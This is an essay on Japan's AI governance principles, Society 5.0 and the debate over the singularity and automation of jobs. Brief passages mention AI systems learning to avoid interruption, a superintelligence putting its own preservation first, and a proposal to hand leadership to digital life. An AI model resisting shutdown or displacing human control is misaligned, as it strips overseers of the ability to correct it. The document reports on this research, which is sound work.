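# Japan's Government AI Guidelines and the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, 2016–2019

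## Background: who wrote Japan's AI principles, and why from 2016

Japan's government AI principles are non-binding texts that ministries and expert councils wrote between 2016 and 2019 to guide the people who build, sell and use artificial intelligence (AI). They are among the earliest such texts from any government. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC; 総務省, Sōmushō), which is responsible for telecommunications, issued guidelines for developers in 2017 and for users in 2019. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy across ministries under the prime minister, hosted the councils that wrote a 2017 report on AI and society and the 2019 Social Principles of Human-Centric AI.

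Work on the principles began during what Japanese commentators called the third AI boom. Yutaka Matsuo, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, explained the boom to an MIC study group on 6 February 2015, and his slides are in the meeting papers, 総務省's *インテリジェント化が加速するＩＣＴの未来像に関する研究会 第１回 議事次第* (2015). The first boom, from 1956, relied on search and logical inference, and the second on expert knowledge that people entered into the machine. The third came from deep learning, in which many-layered neural networks learn from data which features matter, so programmers don't have to specify how a dog differs from a wolf. Matsuo called this AI's first breakthrough in fifty years. He also listed foreign companies' spending on it, including Google's 2014 purchase of the British firm DeepMind for 400 million dollars.

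In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go, by four games to one. A month later The Nation, in *Artificial intelligence rules on agenda for G-7 tech ministers* (2016), cited the win as a sign of rapid progress and reported growing calls to keep AI programs from "running out of control and harming humans". The match brought the subject a mass audience, but the ministry had begun its work thirteen months before it. Public interest also predated the match. In September 2015 more than 600 people filled a Tokyo event on the "singularity", the supposed moment when machines overtake human intelligence, according to Dentsu-ho's *The Grand Hypothesis of "Singularity"* (2015). In 2016 Japan also had a new opportunity, because it hosted the G7 and could put AI principles on the agenda of a ministers' meeting.

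### The ministries and their councils

The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) took part in AI policy mainly through research and industrial strategy, and it wrote none of the four main texts on principles. On 12 April 2016 Prime Minister Shinzo Abe called for research targets and a roadmap for commercial AI. Six days later METI, MIC and the education and science ministry set up a joint AI Technology Strategy Council to steer research and bring its results into use (MIC panel ＡＩネットワーク化検討会議, Report 2016, *ＡＩネットワーク化の影響とリスク*).

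In a revised IT plan of 20 May 2016, the cabinet gave MIC and the Cabinet Office the task of promoting principles for AI research that other countries could also refer to. The plan listed transparency and controllability as examples and scheduled the work from fiscal 2016 to fiscal 2021. MIC (総務省) reproduced the passage in its background slides from autumn 2016, *検討の背景及び今後の検討事項*. The Cabinet Office's own Advisory Board on Artificial Intelligence and Human Society followed on 30 May, under the minister for science and technology policy. Its brief tied AI to Society 5.0, the government's name for a future society run on data from the physical world. The cabinet had given one task to two bodies, which probably helps explain why Japan ended up with more than one list of principles.

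Both bodies worked through expert councils, as Japanese ministries usually do when they take up a new subject. Under the terms of reference of MIC's 2015 study group, for example, the head of the ministry's research arm, the Institute for Information and Communications Policy, convened the group, and a department of the institute acted as secretariat. The chair called the meetings, which were open to the public, and the ministry generally published the papers. The twelve members were invited: six company executives (including the presidents of NTT Data and of Intel's Japanese arm), four professors, the head of an economic research centre and a newspaper editorial writer. According to the minutes of the third meeting (総務省, 2015), ten members attended with six people from the ministry, one of whom, a deputy to the minister, opened the session.

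Officials in such a secretariat also prepare drafts for the experts to discuss. When MIC's later panel began work in autumn 2016, ministry officials gave it a five-part outline of the future guidelines, draft wording for eight principles and a list of points to settle. They also offered three possible structures: a single text for all fields, a separate text for each field, or a common text with field-specific texts beneath it. The experts could and did depart from these proposals, but used them as their starting point. A council's final report is advice that does not bind companies, and only the Diet, Japan's parliament, could turn its contents into a statute.

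### Soft law

Soft law means written norms that guide conduct but carry no legal penalty, while hard law means statutes and regulations that the state can enforce, for instance through fines or prosecution. MIC's experts initially left open the choice between them. Their interim report of April 2016, 総務省's *ＡＩネットワーク化が拓く智連社会（ＷＩＮＳ）* (2016), distinguished administrative and criminal regulation from agreements among stakeholders and industry standards, and left the division of roles between the two for later study.

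The developers' guidelines were written as soft law, for reasons set out in the Conference toward AI Network Society's *Draft AI R&D Guidelines for International Discussions* (2017). AI technology was still "in the middle of development", so the experts thought it wrong to treat the principles as a first step towards regulation. Services that use AI cross borders over networks, so they wanted norms that many countries could share. They also wanted to avoid favouring one technique over another or placing excessive burdens on developers, and they expected to revise the text often. Because the guidelines would not be binding, the Conference felt free to address them to all developers of AI systems that can connect to a network.

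MIC also had a model in earlier guidelines from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich democracies. The OECD had adopted guidelines on privacy in 1980, information security in 1992 and cryptography in 1997. Each set was a recommendation to governments and consisted of a few short principles with explanatory comments. The autumn 2016 slides set out the structure and drafting history of all three. The privacy guidelines had taken more than two years from the first expert meeting to adoption, and the cryptography guidelines had taken about one.

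Press coverage could make the plan sound stricter than it was. In their interim report, MIC's experts proposed only a framework for international reference. The next day, The Nation reported that the government wanted international rules "with which AI developers will have to comply". Tsuchiya (2018), an MIC official, later described the Japanese proposal as "non-regulatory and non-binding" in *Towards AI Network Society*.

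### From the 2015 study group to the Conference

MIC set up the 2015 group to study how society would change as information and communications technology grew more intelligent. Jun Murai, a dean at Keio University, chaired it. Its terms of reference opened with the claim that computers might overtake human beings in 2045. The group was to consider how Japan could stay competitive and what people would need to think about to master the new technology.

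According to the English abstract of the group's findings, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Report 2015* (2015), most members expected that by 2045 AI would be better than people at some things, but that no machine would equal a human being in all physical and social abilities. Some thought a superintelligence might appear later. The group asked the world's nations to immediately begin studying the effects and risks of intelligent machines.

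In February 2016, MIC acted on its own request by setting up a second panel, the Conference on Networking among AIs. It had 37 members and was chaired by Osamu Sudo of the University of Tokyo. Company executives had made up half of the first group, but the second panel's membership list shows only academics, practising lawyers and researchers at institutes, and no company posts. The panel looked ahead to the 2040s and worked fast, holding five full meetings and thirteen meetings of sub-groups on the economy, on society and on law and risk. Its interim report came out on 15 April, two weeks before the G7 meeting.

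At that meeting, in Takamatsu on 29 and 30 April 2016, the minister, Sanae Takaichi, proposed that the G7 countries lead an international discussion of AI's social effects and of principles for developing it. She handed out the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*, which contained eight draft principles. The other countries agreed to the discussion.

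The panel concluded its work with Report 2016, dated 20 June, which listed twenty future tasks. The first was to draft guidelines for AI research. To continue the work, MIC set up the Conference toward AI Network Society ("the Conference") on 31 October 2016, again with Sudo as chair. Tsuchiya described it as an advisory expert group with members from industry and universities, and observers from government agencies, national research institutes and an industry group. It had one committee for the research principles and another for impacts and risks. The Conference wrote both sets of MIC guidelines.

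### AI networking and the Wisdom Network Society

MIC used the phrase "AI networking" throughout its work. It means connecting AI systems to each other and to other kinds of system over the internet or other communication networks. For example, a delivery drone might take orders from a household robot. The idea made AI a natural subject for a telecommunications ministry. It also shaped the experts' view of danger, because a fault in one machine could spread to others, and several systems that each worked properly could together produce an unwanted result.

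The 2016 panel expected AI networking to advance in four stages:

1. An AI system works alone, perhaps over the internet but without linking up with other AI, and assists people.
2. AI systems form networks with each other, and whole areas of society, such as transport, begin to adjust themselves automatically.
3. AI networks extend human abilities, both physical and mental, for instance through artificial limbs that a person moves by thought.
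4. Human beings and AI networks coexist.

The panel set no firm dates for these stages, but it forecast effects for each decade from the 2020s to the 2040s. It also estimated that AI networking, together with robots and connected devices, would add 121 trillion yen to Japan's yearly output by 2045.

The panel proposed an ideal for the fourth stage, the Wisdom Network Society (智連社会, abbreviated WINS in English). The Japanese name uses the character 智 (wisdom), which has the same reading, *chi*, as 知 (knowledge). Machines would handle data, information and knowledge, and people would supply the wisdom to apply them to real problems. The Conference later defined it as a society in which people "live in harmony with AI networks" and data and knowledge circulate freely and safely.

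Eight basic ideas went with it. Everyone should share in the benefits. Individuals should use AI networks safely, as self-determining persons with dignity. Research should be innovative and competition fair. Technology and institutions together should keep AI networks controllable and transparent, and decisions about the networks should be democratic. The other three ideas were harmony between physical space and cyberspace, lively local communities, and help with global problems such as environmental damage and inequality. The list was mostly hopeful, but it included control from the start.

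### Control, autonomy and long-term risk

Controllability is the ability of people to supervise an AI system and take countermeasures. In its 2017 draft, the Conference counted monitoring and warnings as supervision, and shutdown, disconnection from the network and repair as countermeasures. It allowed both human beings and "other trustworthy AI systems" to do this work.

Autonomy has two meanings in these texts, and Japanese uses the same word, 自律 (*jiritsu*), for both. Individual autonomy is a person's self-determination, which AI could damage by steering their decisions without their knowledge. Machine autonomy is a system's capacity to act without human direction, as in a self-driving car or an autonomous weapon. The promise in the Japanese principles to respect autonomy refers to individual autonomy and does not in itself limit how independently a machine may act.

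In a footnote to the draft, the Conference toward AI Network Society explained that its definition of AI applied mainly to the "narrow" AI already in use, which could perform only one kind of intellectual task. It added that the definition could also cover autonomous AI and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to perform most intellectual tasks, if these could change their own outputs or programs by learning or other methods.

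Long-term AI risk is harm expected from future AI much more capable than the AI of the time, including a permanent loss of human control. In their interim report of April 2016, MIC's experts listed two dangers under "loss of control": an AI network that runs wild, and the birth of a superintelligence or the arrival of the singularity. They expected loss of control to become a real risk only in the fourth stage. When officials summarised the panel's table of risks for the new Conference that autumn, they included the runaway network but not the superintelligence.

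### The main texts

The texts differ little in legal status but more in whom they address. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications describes both the 2017 and the 2019 guidelines as non-regulatory and non-binding soft law. The 2019 Utilization Guidelines, for example, are meant mainly for companies that provide AI services or use AI in their business, and We Count's *Conference toward AI Network Society's AI Utilization Guidelines* notes that these users are to act voluntarily.

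| Date | Text | Author | Addressee | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29–30 April 2016 | Eight proposed principles for AI research and development | MIC | G7 governments | Discussion paper |
| March 2017 | Report on Artificial Intelligence and Human Society | Advisory Board, Cabinet Office | Minister for science and technology policy | Advisory report, no legal force |
| 28 July 2017 | Draft AI R&D Guidelines for International Discussions | The Conference, MIC | Developers; G7 and OECD as forums for discussion | Draft soft law |
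| 29 March 2019 | Social Principles of Human-Centric AI | Councils hosted by the Cabinet Office | Society as a whole, including the state, developers and operators | Soft law, adopted as government policy |
| 9 August 2019 | AI Utilization Guidelines | The Conference, MIC | Users, above all service providers and business users | Soft law |

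## Society 5.0: the national vision behind the principles

The experts who wrote Japan's AI principles worked under a national goal that the cabinet had already set. On 22 January 2016, three months before the G7 ministers met in Takamatsu, the cabinet adopted the Fifth Science and Technology Basic Plan, which introduced the term Society 5.0. Japanese governments have drawn up such plans since 1996, under a 1995 law, to set research priorities. The Council for Science, Technology and Innovation, a Cabinet Office body chaired by the prime minister, prepares the plans. Its draft, *Report on The 5th Science and Technology Basic Plan* (2015), already contained the term and most of the final wording.

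Society 5.0 was at first the name of a campaign to build a "super smart society". The Government of Japan's *The 5th Science and Technology Basic Plan* (2016) describes a society that supplies goods and services to the people who need them, at the right time and in the right amount. Everyone would have access to good services regardless of age, sex, region or language. According to a footnote, the name includes the number 5.0 because the new society follows hunter-gatherer, agricultural, industrial and information society.

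Yuko Harayama, an executive member of the council, gave each stage a different value in slides for a meeting at the Royal Society in London on 29 November 2016. In the slides, which the Cabinet Office of Japan published, hunting and gathering stood for sustainability, farming for inclusiveness, industry for efficiency and the information age for the power of intellect.

A later, better-known definition describes "a human-centered society" that combines economic development with the solution of social problems by closely integrating cyberspace and physical space. The Cabinet Office of Japan's web page *Society 5.0* credits this definition to the 2016 plan, but the passage of the plan that introduces the term doesn't contain the word "human-centered". Harayama's slides from that November do use the word, as the opposite of "technology-driven". The title of the 2019 Social Principles later used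 the similar word "human-centric".

The government presented Society 5.0 as Japan's answer to industrial programmes abroad, such as Germany's "Industry 4.0" and "Made in China 2025". Those programmes concentrated on manufacturing, whereas Japan wanted to extend the same methods to transport, health care, finance and public services. Society 5.0 soon extended beyond research policy. According to the introduction to a 2017 interview with Harayama published by Hitachi, the government included it in its basic economic and fiscal policy for 2016 and in its growth strategy.

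### From sensor to service

The legal scholar Souichirou Kozuka (2018), in *Japan's Response to New Technologies*, quotes the Cabinet Office's account of how Society 5.0 should work. With some detail from other official texts, the process has four steps:

1. Sensors in the physical world gather data about people, vehicles, machines and the environment.
2. Networks carry the data into cyberspace, meaning for example a supercomputer, as the education and science ministry explains in MEXT's *Society 5.0 Envisioned on the Frontispiece* (2023).
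3. AI analyses the accumulated data.
4. The results return to people in the physical world, as information or through machines. Actuators, the parts that make a machine move, turn the computer's output into action.

The government expected most of the benefit to come from connecting systems that had worked separately. It planned a common platform with standard interfaces and data formats, so that one system could use another's data. All the systems were to have access to satellite positioning, three-dimensional maps and weather records. This plan was close to what MIC called AI networking, and it depended on the same connections that worried MIC's experts.

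In March 2017 the AI Technology Strategy Council, a joint body of three ministries, published a strategy, summarised in the Institute for Future Engineering's *ディープラーニング（深層学習）を中心とする第3世代型人工知能の限界を探る調査研究* (2018). For elderly care, the council wanted to turn medical and care records into big data and apply AI to them, so that better prevention would let people stay healthy for longer and keep working in old age. It expected each field to use its own data until about 2020 and to share data with other fields by 2025 or 2030, after which the fields would grow together.

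As an example of the last step, the business publication Raconteur describes robots that look after old people and use body sensors to signal when a human should come. Staff can then care for more people, but safety depends on the machine recognising that something is wrong. Neither the council's goal nor the 2016 plan's outline of the care system addresses such questions of supervision.

The government admitted that it could not connect everything at once, and gave priority to eleven systems. It chose intelligent transport, the energy supply chain and new manufacturing as the core because it expected them to help link other systems and improve industrial competitiveness. Community care for the elderly was among the eleven but not in the core, although ageing was one of the main reasons the government gave for the project.

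### The demographic case for AI

Japan already had the oldest population of any large country. In the 2015 census, 27 per cent of its people were 65 or older, and the population had shrunk for the first time since the census began in 1920. Workers were also scarce. In 2016, public employment offices averaged 1.36 openings for every applicant. In the Fifth Plan, the government listed the low birth rate, ageing, the decline of rural communities, energy, resources and food among the country's most pressing problems. It warned that the rising cost of social security and the repair of old infrastructure would hold back the economy and living standards.

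The government hoped that connected systems and AI would help Japan deal with ageing, energy shortages and natural disasters. It also hoped to earn money by exporting the systems that had worked at home, which would turn these problems into "strengths". An ageing Japan would be the first market for products that other countries would need later.

Keidanren, the federation of Japan's large companies, embraced the vision. Its 2017 paper *Revitalizing Japan by Realizing Society 5.0* listed a falling population and "super-ageing" among the problems of Society 4.0, and promised "freedom from population constraints" in Society 5.0. According to the paper, a smart society would not need to fear a smaller population, and output per head would double. It also promised that older people and women could participate fully in society, and that crime, disasters and cyberattacks would do "zero damage".

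Keidanren also had a direct part in policy, as the two heads of its committee on future industry and technology sat on the AI Technology Strategy Council. They were two of the nine ordinary members on the Institute for Future Engineering's list, and the other seven led universities or national research bodies.

In its 2018 recommendations, *Toward Social Implementation of Artificial Intelligence to Realize SDGs and Society 5.0*, the electronics industry association JEITA drew on the demographic case to argue that AI exists for the sake of society and "should be actively used". JEITA took its list of social problems, including the low birth rate and the cost of nursing care, from the Fifth Plan. It also accepted that a company's responsibility continues after the sale. Because a system that learns may behave in ways its users did not expect, JEITA wanted providers to record and monitor unusual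 behaviour, and asked for laws that would give users a safety net.

### What the vision does to the idea of risk

If a country has too few nurses, drivers and builders, adopting AI slowly or doing without it is also risky, because old people may wait for care and villages may lose their bus. Caution is then no longer the obviously safe choice. The Fifth Plan does not say this about AI, but it follows easily from the plan's argument. In her London slides, Harayama raised it as an open question, asking about the risk of "using" or "not using" AI. She also listed both "exaggerated fear" of AI and "excessive dependence" on it as things to avoid.

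Nine years later the government made the argument openly. In December 2025 it adopted its first basic plan on AI, warning that Japan was behind both other advanced nations and some smaller economies, and that the gap was growing every year (Jiji Press, *Japan Govt Adopts 1st Basic Plan on AI*, 2025). Faster use of AI came first among the plan's policies. The July 2026 version again listed "Accelerating AI Deployment" first (Cabinet Office of Japan, 2026).

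This reasoning is basically sound. An understaffed care home is unsafe, so it is fair to judge a care robot against the care that people would otherwise receive. Labour shortages also make automation look more like relief than a threat, although many Japanese people still feared for their jobs. Comparing AI with the alternative works best for limited, correctable harms, such as a faulty sensor or a bad recommendation. It gives little guidance on irreversible harms, such as a permanent loss of control over AI, because they are hard to weigh against the benefits of adopting AI a few years sooner.

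The Fifth Plan's passage on the super smart society doesn't mention that kind of harm. It mentions cyberattacks, which could do more physical damage once everything is connected, and questions about privacy and the responsibility of manufacturers and service providers. The government proposed to counter cyberattacks by building security in from the design stage. It called this a source of "industrial value and international competitiveness", treating safety as a quality of a good product. It treated machine autonomy as a benefit, since linked systems would widen "the range of autonomy and automation" and create new value.

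The plan lists AI as one of seven basic technologies for the platform, along with network equipment and data analysis. The government wanted natural and social scientists to work together on AI and to consider how the new technologies would affect people and society, but it was planning for AI as a component of larger systems. Harayama likewise said the Cabinet Office's Advisory Board concentrated on near-future technologies, "not science fiction!" MIC's experts had included a runaway network and a superintelligence in their list of risks that same spring, so the narrower view was a choice rather than simply a result of what was known in 2016.

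### Objections and replies

Society 5.0 is easy to support partly because it is so vague. Each of the eleven systems was to have performance goals, but the plan's description of the super smart society includes no test for whether Japan had achieved it. MIC, which had started its own studies a year earlier, also had its own official ideal, the Wisdom Network Society. Kozuka saw a possible conflict between MIC's work and Society 5.0, which the whole cabinet had adopted, and thought the government would have to fit MIC's guidelines into Society 5.0. The breadth of Society 5.0 probably made this easier, because hardly any principle for AI would have contradicted it.

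Defenders of Society 5.0 see its breadth as a merit. Deguchi (2020), in *Habitat Innovation for Realizing Vision of "Society 5.0"*, presents it as more than a policy led by science and technology. In this account, it combines several ideas about the society that should follow the digital revolution, including the merging of cyberspace with physical space. Fukuyama (2018), in *Society 5.0*, stresses attention to each person's needs, whatever their age, sex, region or language. These accounts explain what the vision is for but not what to do when its aims conflict, for example when a company's growth depends on data that people would prefer to keep private.

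That conflict is inherent, because a society that anticipates people's needs must know a great deal about them. The plan lists "human activity data" among the material to collect and analyse. The government proposed research on protecting personal information. Harayama named more specific risks, including discrimination and the "loss of public anonymity", and asked how to secure people's freedom not to use AI. On its web page, the Cabinet Office now expects "every element of society" to have a digital twin, a working computer model of the real thing. It says that human-centred values will guide the process and that citizens will play a central role in decisions, but the page doesn't explain how a citizen could refuse to be part of the model.

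The vision also contains a good deal of national ambition. The government wanted to build "the world's first super smart society", and MEXT's 2017 white paper, *Challenges in Realizing a Super Smart Society*, was subtitled "Japan as a Global Frontrunner". The Fifth Plan presents Japan's solutions as a contribution to other countries, which face many of the same problems. But hoping to be first gives a country another reason to regard delay as a loss.

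Public support was less certain. Harayama wanted "everybody on board" and spoke of web questionnaires and workshops. JEITA called for wider and more accurate public understanding of AI's risks and benefits. It also planned activities to improve AI's "social acceptance", treating public doubt partly as something for industry to overcome.

### The term after 2019

The 2019 Social Principles kept Society 5.0 as the goal and called for an "AI-Ready Society" as the way to reach it. On 26 March 2021, the cabinet adopted the Sixth Basic Plan, which redefined Society 5.0 as a society that is sustainable and resilient against threats and uncertainty, keeps people safe, and lets each person achieve their own kind of well-being. By then the Covid-19 pandemic had begun, and the government was disappointed with its progress. According to the plan's official outline, digitalisation had become an end in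 itself, and organisations had mostly used it to make existing work more efficient, leaving its real power unused. In the same year, the economy ministry, METI (2021), used Society 5.0 as the starting point for "agile governance", an approach meant to let rules keep pace with fast innovation.

Society 5.0 is no longer central to Japan's science and technology plans. In the Seventh Basic Plan of 27 March 2026, the government only keeps "the existing Society 5.0 in mind" when describing the future society it wants, and its new aims are a strong economy and national security. The plan's four-page official summary doesn't use the term. Nor did Sanae Takaichi, who had proposed the AI principles in Takamatsu and was now prime minister, when she presented the plan. Her speech, in the Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *Council for Science, Technology and Innovation* (2026), was about growth, security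 and 60 trillion yen of public research spending. Adnkronos' *Japan to Promote R&D for Dual-Use Goods Technology* (2026) reports that AI became a "national strategic technology" that Japan should develop at home and keep from leaking abroad. The OECD's *7th Basic Plan for the Promotion of Science and Technology* (2026) describes the same shift from a social vision to research strength, growth and economic security.

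The demographic argument for Society 5.0 has remained in use longer than the slogan. In the Seventh Plan, the government warns that the shortage of workers is becoming structural and that even minimum public services may become hard to maintain. It also asks people to recognise both the "light and shadow" of technology. The problems it lists are changes in employment, leaks of personal data, invasions of privacy, inequality, and ethical and legal issues.

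## The public debate over the singularity and jobs

The government hoped that AI would make up for Japan's shortage of workers. But many Japanese readers learned about AI from popular books forecasting that machines would take a large share of jobs and then surpass humanity in 2045. Officials followed this debate closely, and several participants advised them.

### The 2045 problem

The singularity became known in Japan as "the 2045 problem" (2045年問題), the title of a 2013 book by Takuya Matsuda, an astrophysicist and emeritus professor at Kobe University. In a conference paper of the same title, Matsuda (2014) defined the singularity as the point at which computers far exceed human ability and after which nobody can predict history. In a later article for the Information Processing Society of Japan, he set the threshold at machines exceeding the intellectual capacity of all humanity combined.

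The prediction that the singularity would arrive in about 2045 came from the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected AI to become conscious in about 2029. Kurzweil argued that technology improves exponentially, as computer chips had done for decades. Tsukamoto (2015), in *人類とICTの未来*, quoted the calculation behind the date. By the mid-2040s, a thousand dollars would buy a computer capable of 10<sup>26</sup> calculations a second, and the machine intelligence created in a single year would be about a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2005.

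Masahiko Tsukamoto, a computer engineer at Kobe University, thought most people had imagined machines smarter than themselves but had not considered the next step, in which those machines take over science and make it advance explosively. He complained that the idea was little known in Japan and absent from the government's long-term strategy. A month after his article appeared, MIC's study group held its first meeting, with the year 2045 in its terms of reference. By November, Dentsu-ho was remarking on how quickly 2045 had become familiar.

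Matsuda was gloomier than Kurzweil. He expected industrial civilisation to run short of resources within decades, after which humanity would either fall back into a Stone Age or become something superhuman. He described Kurzweil's hope that people would upload their minds and live for ever, but also the possibility that computers would rule or destroy them. He compared the drones and combat robots that the American military was already developing to Skynet, the defence network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. He wrote that nobody could guarantee that such a system would not malfunction.

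Matsuda also saw a national interest in the question. He thought a conscious AI would learn its values from whoever raised it, as a child does, so an AI raised in the West would be Christian in outlook and one raised in China would put China at the centre of the world. Japan might therefore need its own AI with a "Japanese spirit". He assumed that people could pass their values on to a machine, and asked only whose values it would learn.

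### Matsuo: intelligence without drives

Yutaka Matsuo, who had briefed MIC's study group on deep learning, published his own popular book a month later, *Jinko Chino wa Ningen wo Koeruka* (2015), which asked whether AI would surpass human beings. He gave a short answer in *人工知能の近未来* (2015), a set of interviews by NIRA, a Tokyo policy institute. He argued that AI is a subsystem of human society and would remain a tool, because people set a goal and the machine finds a good way to reach it. He thought AI was unlikely to create better AI even if it reached the level of the human brain.

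Matsuo also chaired the ethics committee of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, which set out the argument more fully in Matsuo, Nishida and colleagues' *人工知能と倫理* (2016). The committee's nine members, including a science-fiction novelist, signed the paper. It reported that almost all the experts in their discussions had dismissed the idea that AI itself was dangerous, and that nobody knew a workable way to build a machine that improves itself. It also cited the deep-learning researchers Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who thought that people were confusing intelligence with the desires to survive and to dominate, which evolution had given to humans but machines would not have.

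Two of the committee's own examples weaken the point about evolution. One was the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imaginary machine that makes as many paper clips as possible and uses human beings as raw material. Such a machine would be dangerous because its goal was badly chosen, even if it had no will to live. The other was research at DeepMind on how to stop a learning system from learning to avoid interruption. This research would have little purpose if people could always switch off a machine that had no survival instinct. The committee found work of this kind convincing, and admitted that experts had misjudged technologies before.

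It considered human misuse a more urgent danger. Its members worried about armed robots, and about chatbots that could win people's affection and then sell them things or lead them into crime. Their draft code of ethics, published in June 2016, asked researchers to examine the risks of their work and warn the public of them.

Matsuo's doubt that AI would create AI has held up less well. Programs that write software on their own, such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, are now ordinary products, and AI research consists largely of writing and testing software.

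### Arai's exam robot

Noriko Arai, a mathematician at the National Institute of Informatics, tested the limits of AI by entering a program in mock university entrance exams, in a project called "Can a robot get into the University of Tokyo?" Japanese exam results use a scale on which the average candidate scores 50 and two-thirds of candidates score between 40 and 60. By 2015, as Arai told NIRA, the program scored about 50 in each subject and did best in history, which depends most on memory. With a good choice of subjects, it had an 80 per cent chance of admission to 80 per cent of private universities.

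Arai did not think the program understood the questions. She compared deep learning to a standard statistical method for finding the main patterns in data, and argued that it could not grasp meaning. She could not imagine higher exam scores leading to rational judgement beyond a human's. In her 2018 book on AI and children's reading, she concluded that no singularity was coming, arguing that computers only calculate and that nobody has a way to express meaning in mathematics.

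Arai reasoned that if a program without understanding could beat the average candidate, it could also do much routine clerical work, and she thought about 30 per cent of white-collar jobs might disappear. Large companies would have to choose between keeping their staff and staying competitive. Families might stop paying for higher education if it led only to jobs that machines could do.

Arai's argument failed as a forecast of performance. Her team gave up on building a system that could get into the University of Tokyo in 2016, but in 2025 OpenAI's general-purpose model o1 scored above the pass mark on the university's own exam. Philosophers can still dispute whether such a model understands what it reads. Even if it does not, the result makes it hard to argue that a lack of understanding will keep machines below human ability.

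### Yamakawa and Takahashi: planning for AGI

Hiroshi Yamakawa and Koichi Takahashi wanted to build the kind of machine that Arai thought impossible. Yamakawa ran the AI laboratory of the internet company Dwango, and Takahashi was a computational biologist at the national research institute RIKEN. In 2015 they helped found the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, a non-profit organisation that promotes research towards AGI, with Yamakawa as its chair.

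The initiative started from the hypothesis that the brain is a set of connected modules, such as the neocortex and the hippocampus. Researchers would use machine learning to reproduce what each module does, then connect the results the way the brain connects its parts. The initiative wanted this work to be open, and its stated aim was a world in which AI lives in harmony with humanity. Recent general-purpose AI came mainly from large language models, not this approach. But the initiative treated AGI as something to prepare for at a time when most Japanese experts considered it too remote to discuss.

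Yamakawa's later work is more concerned with control. *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* examined what an AI system would need to keep itself going in the physical world and why it might try to survive. Yamakawa and Matsuo's *Life revolution scenario* proposed handing leadership to a society of digital life, arguing that humans could not control the effects of increasingly powerful self-replicating technologies. Matsuo's co-authorship is surprising because he had described AI as a tool in 2015. In *Proposing the Post-Singularity Symbiotic Researches*, Yamakawa expected a superintelligence to put its own preservation first and asked how humanity could survive alongside it.

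### Inoue's case for a basic income

Tomohiro Inoue, a macroeconomist at Komazawa University who had first studied computer science, asked what AGI would do to the economy. Inoue (2015), in *The Second Great Divergence*, gave his answer at the first meeting of the Japanese AI society's study group on AGI. In an industrial economy, production needs both machines and workers, so adding more machines without more workers brings less and less. Inoue assumed that AGI would substitute perfectly for human labour. Output (*Y*) then depends only on capital (*K*), which includes AI and robots, and on the level of technology (*A*):

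*Y = AK*

Suppose that society invests a share *s* of its output, a share *δ* of capital wears out each year, and the level of technology, *A*, rises at a rate *g*. Capital then grows at *sA − δ* and output at *sA − δ + g*. Because *A* keeps rising, growth gets faster every year. Wages shrink towards zero as a share of income, so nearly all income goes to the owners of capital. The proportion of people with jobs also shrinks towards zero. Inoue expected countries that adopted AGI early to pull away from the rest, as Europe had done in the industrial revolution.

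Inoue made the case to a wider audience in an October 2015 magazine article, whose headline predicted that only one person in ten would be able to work in thirty years. His book *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of the Economy* followed in 2016. He has since summarised the argument in slides for MIC (Inoue, *2050年の未来社会における仕事の在り方*). He predicts that AGI will appear in about 2030 and that companies could then produce far more, but people without wages could not buy the goods, and the economy might sink into a deflationary slump. He therefore argues that the state should pay everyone a basic income, whatever they earn.

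In the slides, Inoue uses 70,000 yen a month as an example. Paying this to the 125 million people living in Japan in 2015 would have cost about 105 trillion yen a year before any savings on other benefits, more than the whole national budget. Inoue replies that an economy with AGI would be rich enough to pay.

The usual objection is that technology has destroyed jobs for two centuries without causing lasting mass unemployment. Inoue accepts this history, explaining that workers moved from farms to factories and then to services, but he argues that AGI would take the new jobs before displaced workers could. His conclusion assumes that AGI can perfectly substitute for human workers. If some necessary work still requires people, wages need not disappear, and that work might even become better paid.

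Inoue himself allows for such work. In the slides he says that the popular fear that AI will run out of control and destroy humanity contradicts the equally popular fear that it will take every job, because people must keep the important decisions as long as AI might run out of control. This is a good reason for people to keep those decisions, but it does not guarantee that competing companies will pay them to do so.

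### The Nomura–Oxford study

On 2 December 2015 the consultancy Nomura Research Institute published an estimate that greatly intensified the debate about jobs. It worked with Michael Osborne and Carl Benedikt Frey of Oxford University, who had calculated in 2013 that 47 per cent of American workers were in jobs that computers could probably take over. *日本の労働人口の49％が人工知能やロボット等で代替可能に* (2015) put the figure for Japan at 49 per cent within ten to twenty years. Britain's figure was 35 per cent.

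Ueda (2017), in *AIと共存する未来*, explained the method, which had four steps:

1. The researchers took data on 601 occupations from a survey by the Japan Institute for Labour Policy and Training, a government research body. The data described each occupation by 30 factors, such as the skills it required.
2. Experts at an Oxford workshop picked some occupations that computers were certain to take over and others that they were certain not to. Nomura replaced a few to suit Japan.
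3. A machine-learning program found the ten factors that best separated the two groups.
4. The program gave all 601 occupations a probability. Nomura then counted the workers in occupations with a probability of 66 per cent or more.

The program separated the experts' two groups almost perfectly, scoring 98.9 out of 100 on a standard measure. This shows that it learned the experts' opinions, but not that they were right.

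Nomura's list of 100 high-risk jobs included office clerks, bank tellers, supermarket staff, and taxi and bus drivers. Doctors, teachers, care workers, graphic designers and manga artists were among the 100 at low risk. According to the press release, the figure covered only what was technically possible, and labour shortages and other social conditions would affect what actually happened. Nomura's Yumi Wakao called it "only a hypothetical technical calculation" in Vice's *Robots Could Take Over Nearly 50 Percent of Jobs in Japan*. According to an article published by JILPT, the institute that had supplied the data, people online nevertheless took the figure to mean that half of all workers would lose their jobs.

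Nomura Research Institute had begun the project because it expected Japan to run short of workers. It later reversed the framing of its headline result, saying in slides for the labour ministry that automation could rescue "only" 49 per cent of the workforce from the shortage. The result fits uneasily with the hopes for elderly care in Society 5.0, because Nomura had rated care work as hard to automate.

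### Why other estimates were lower

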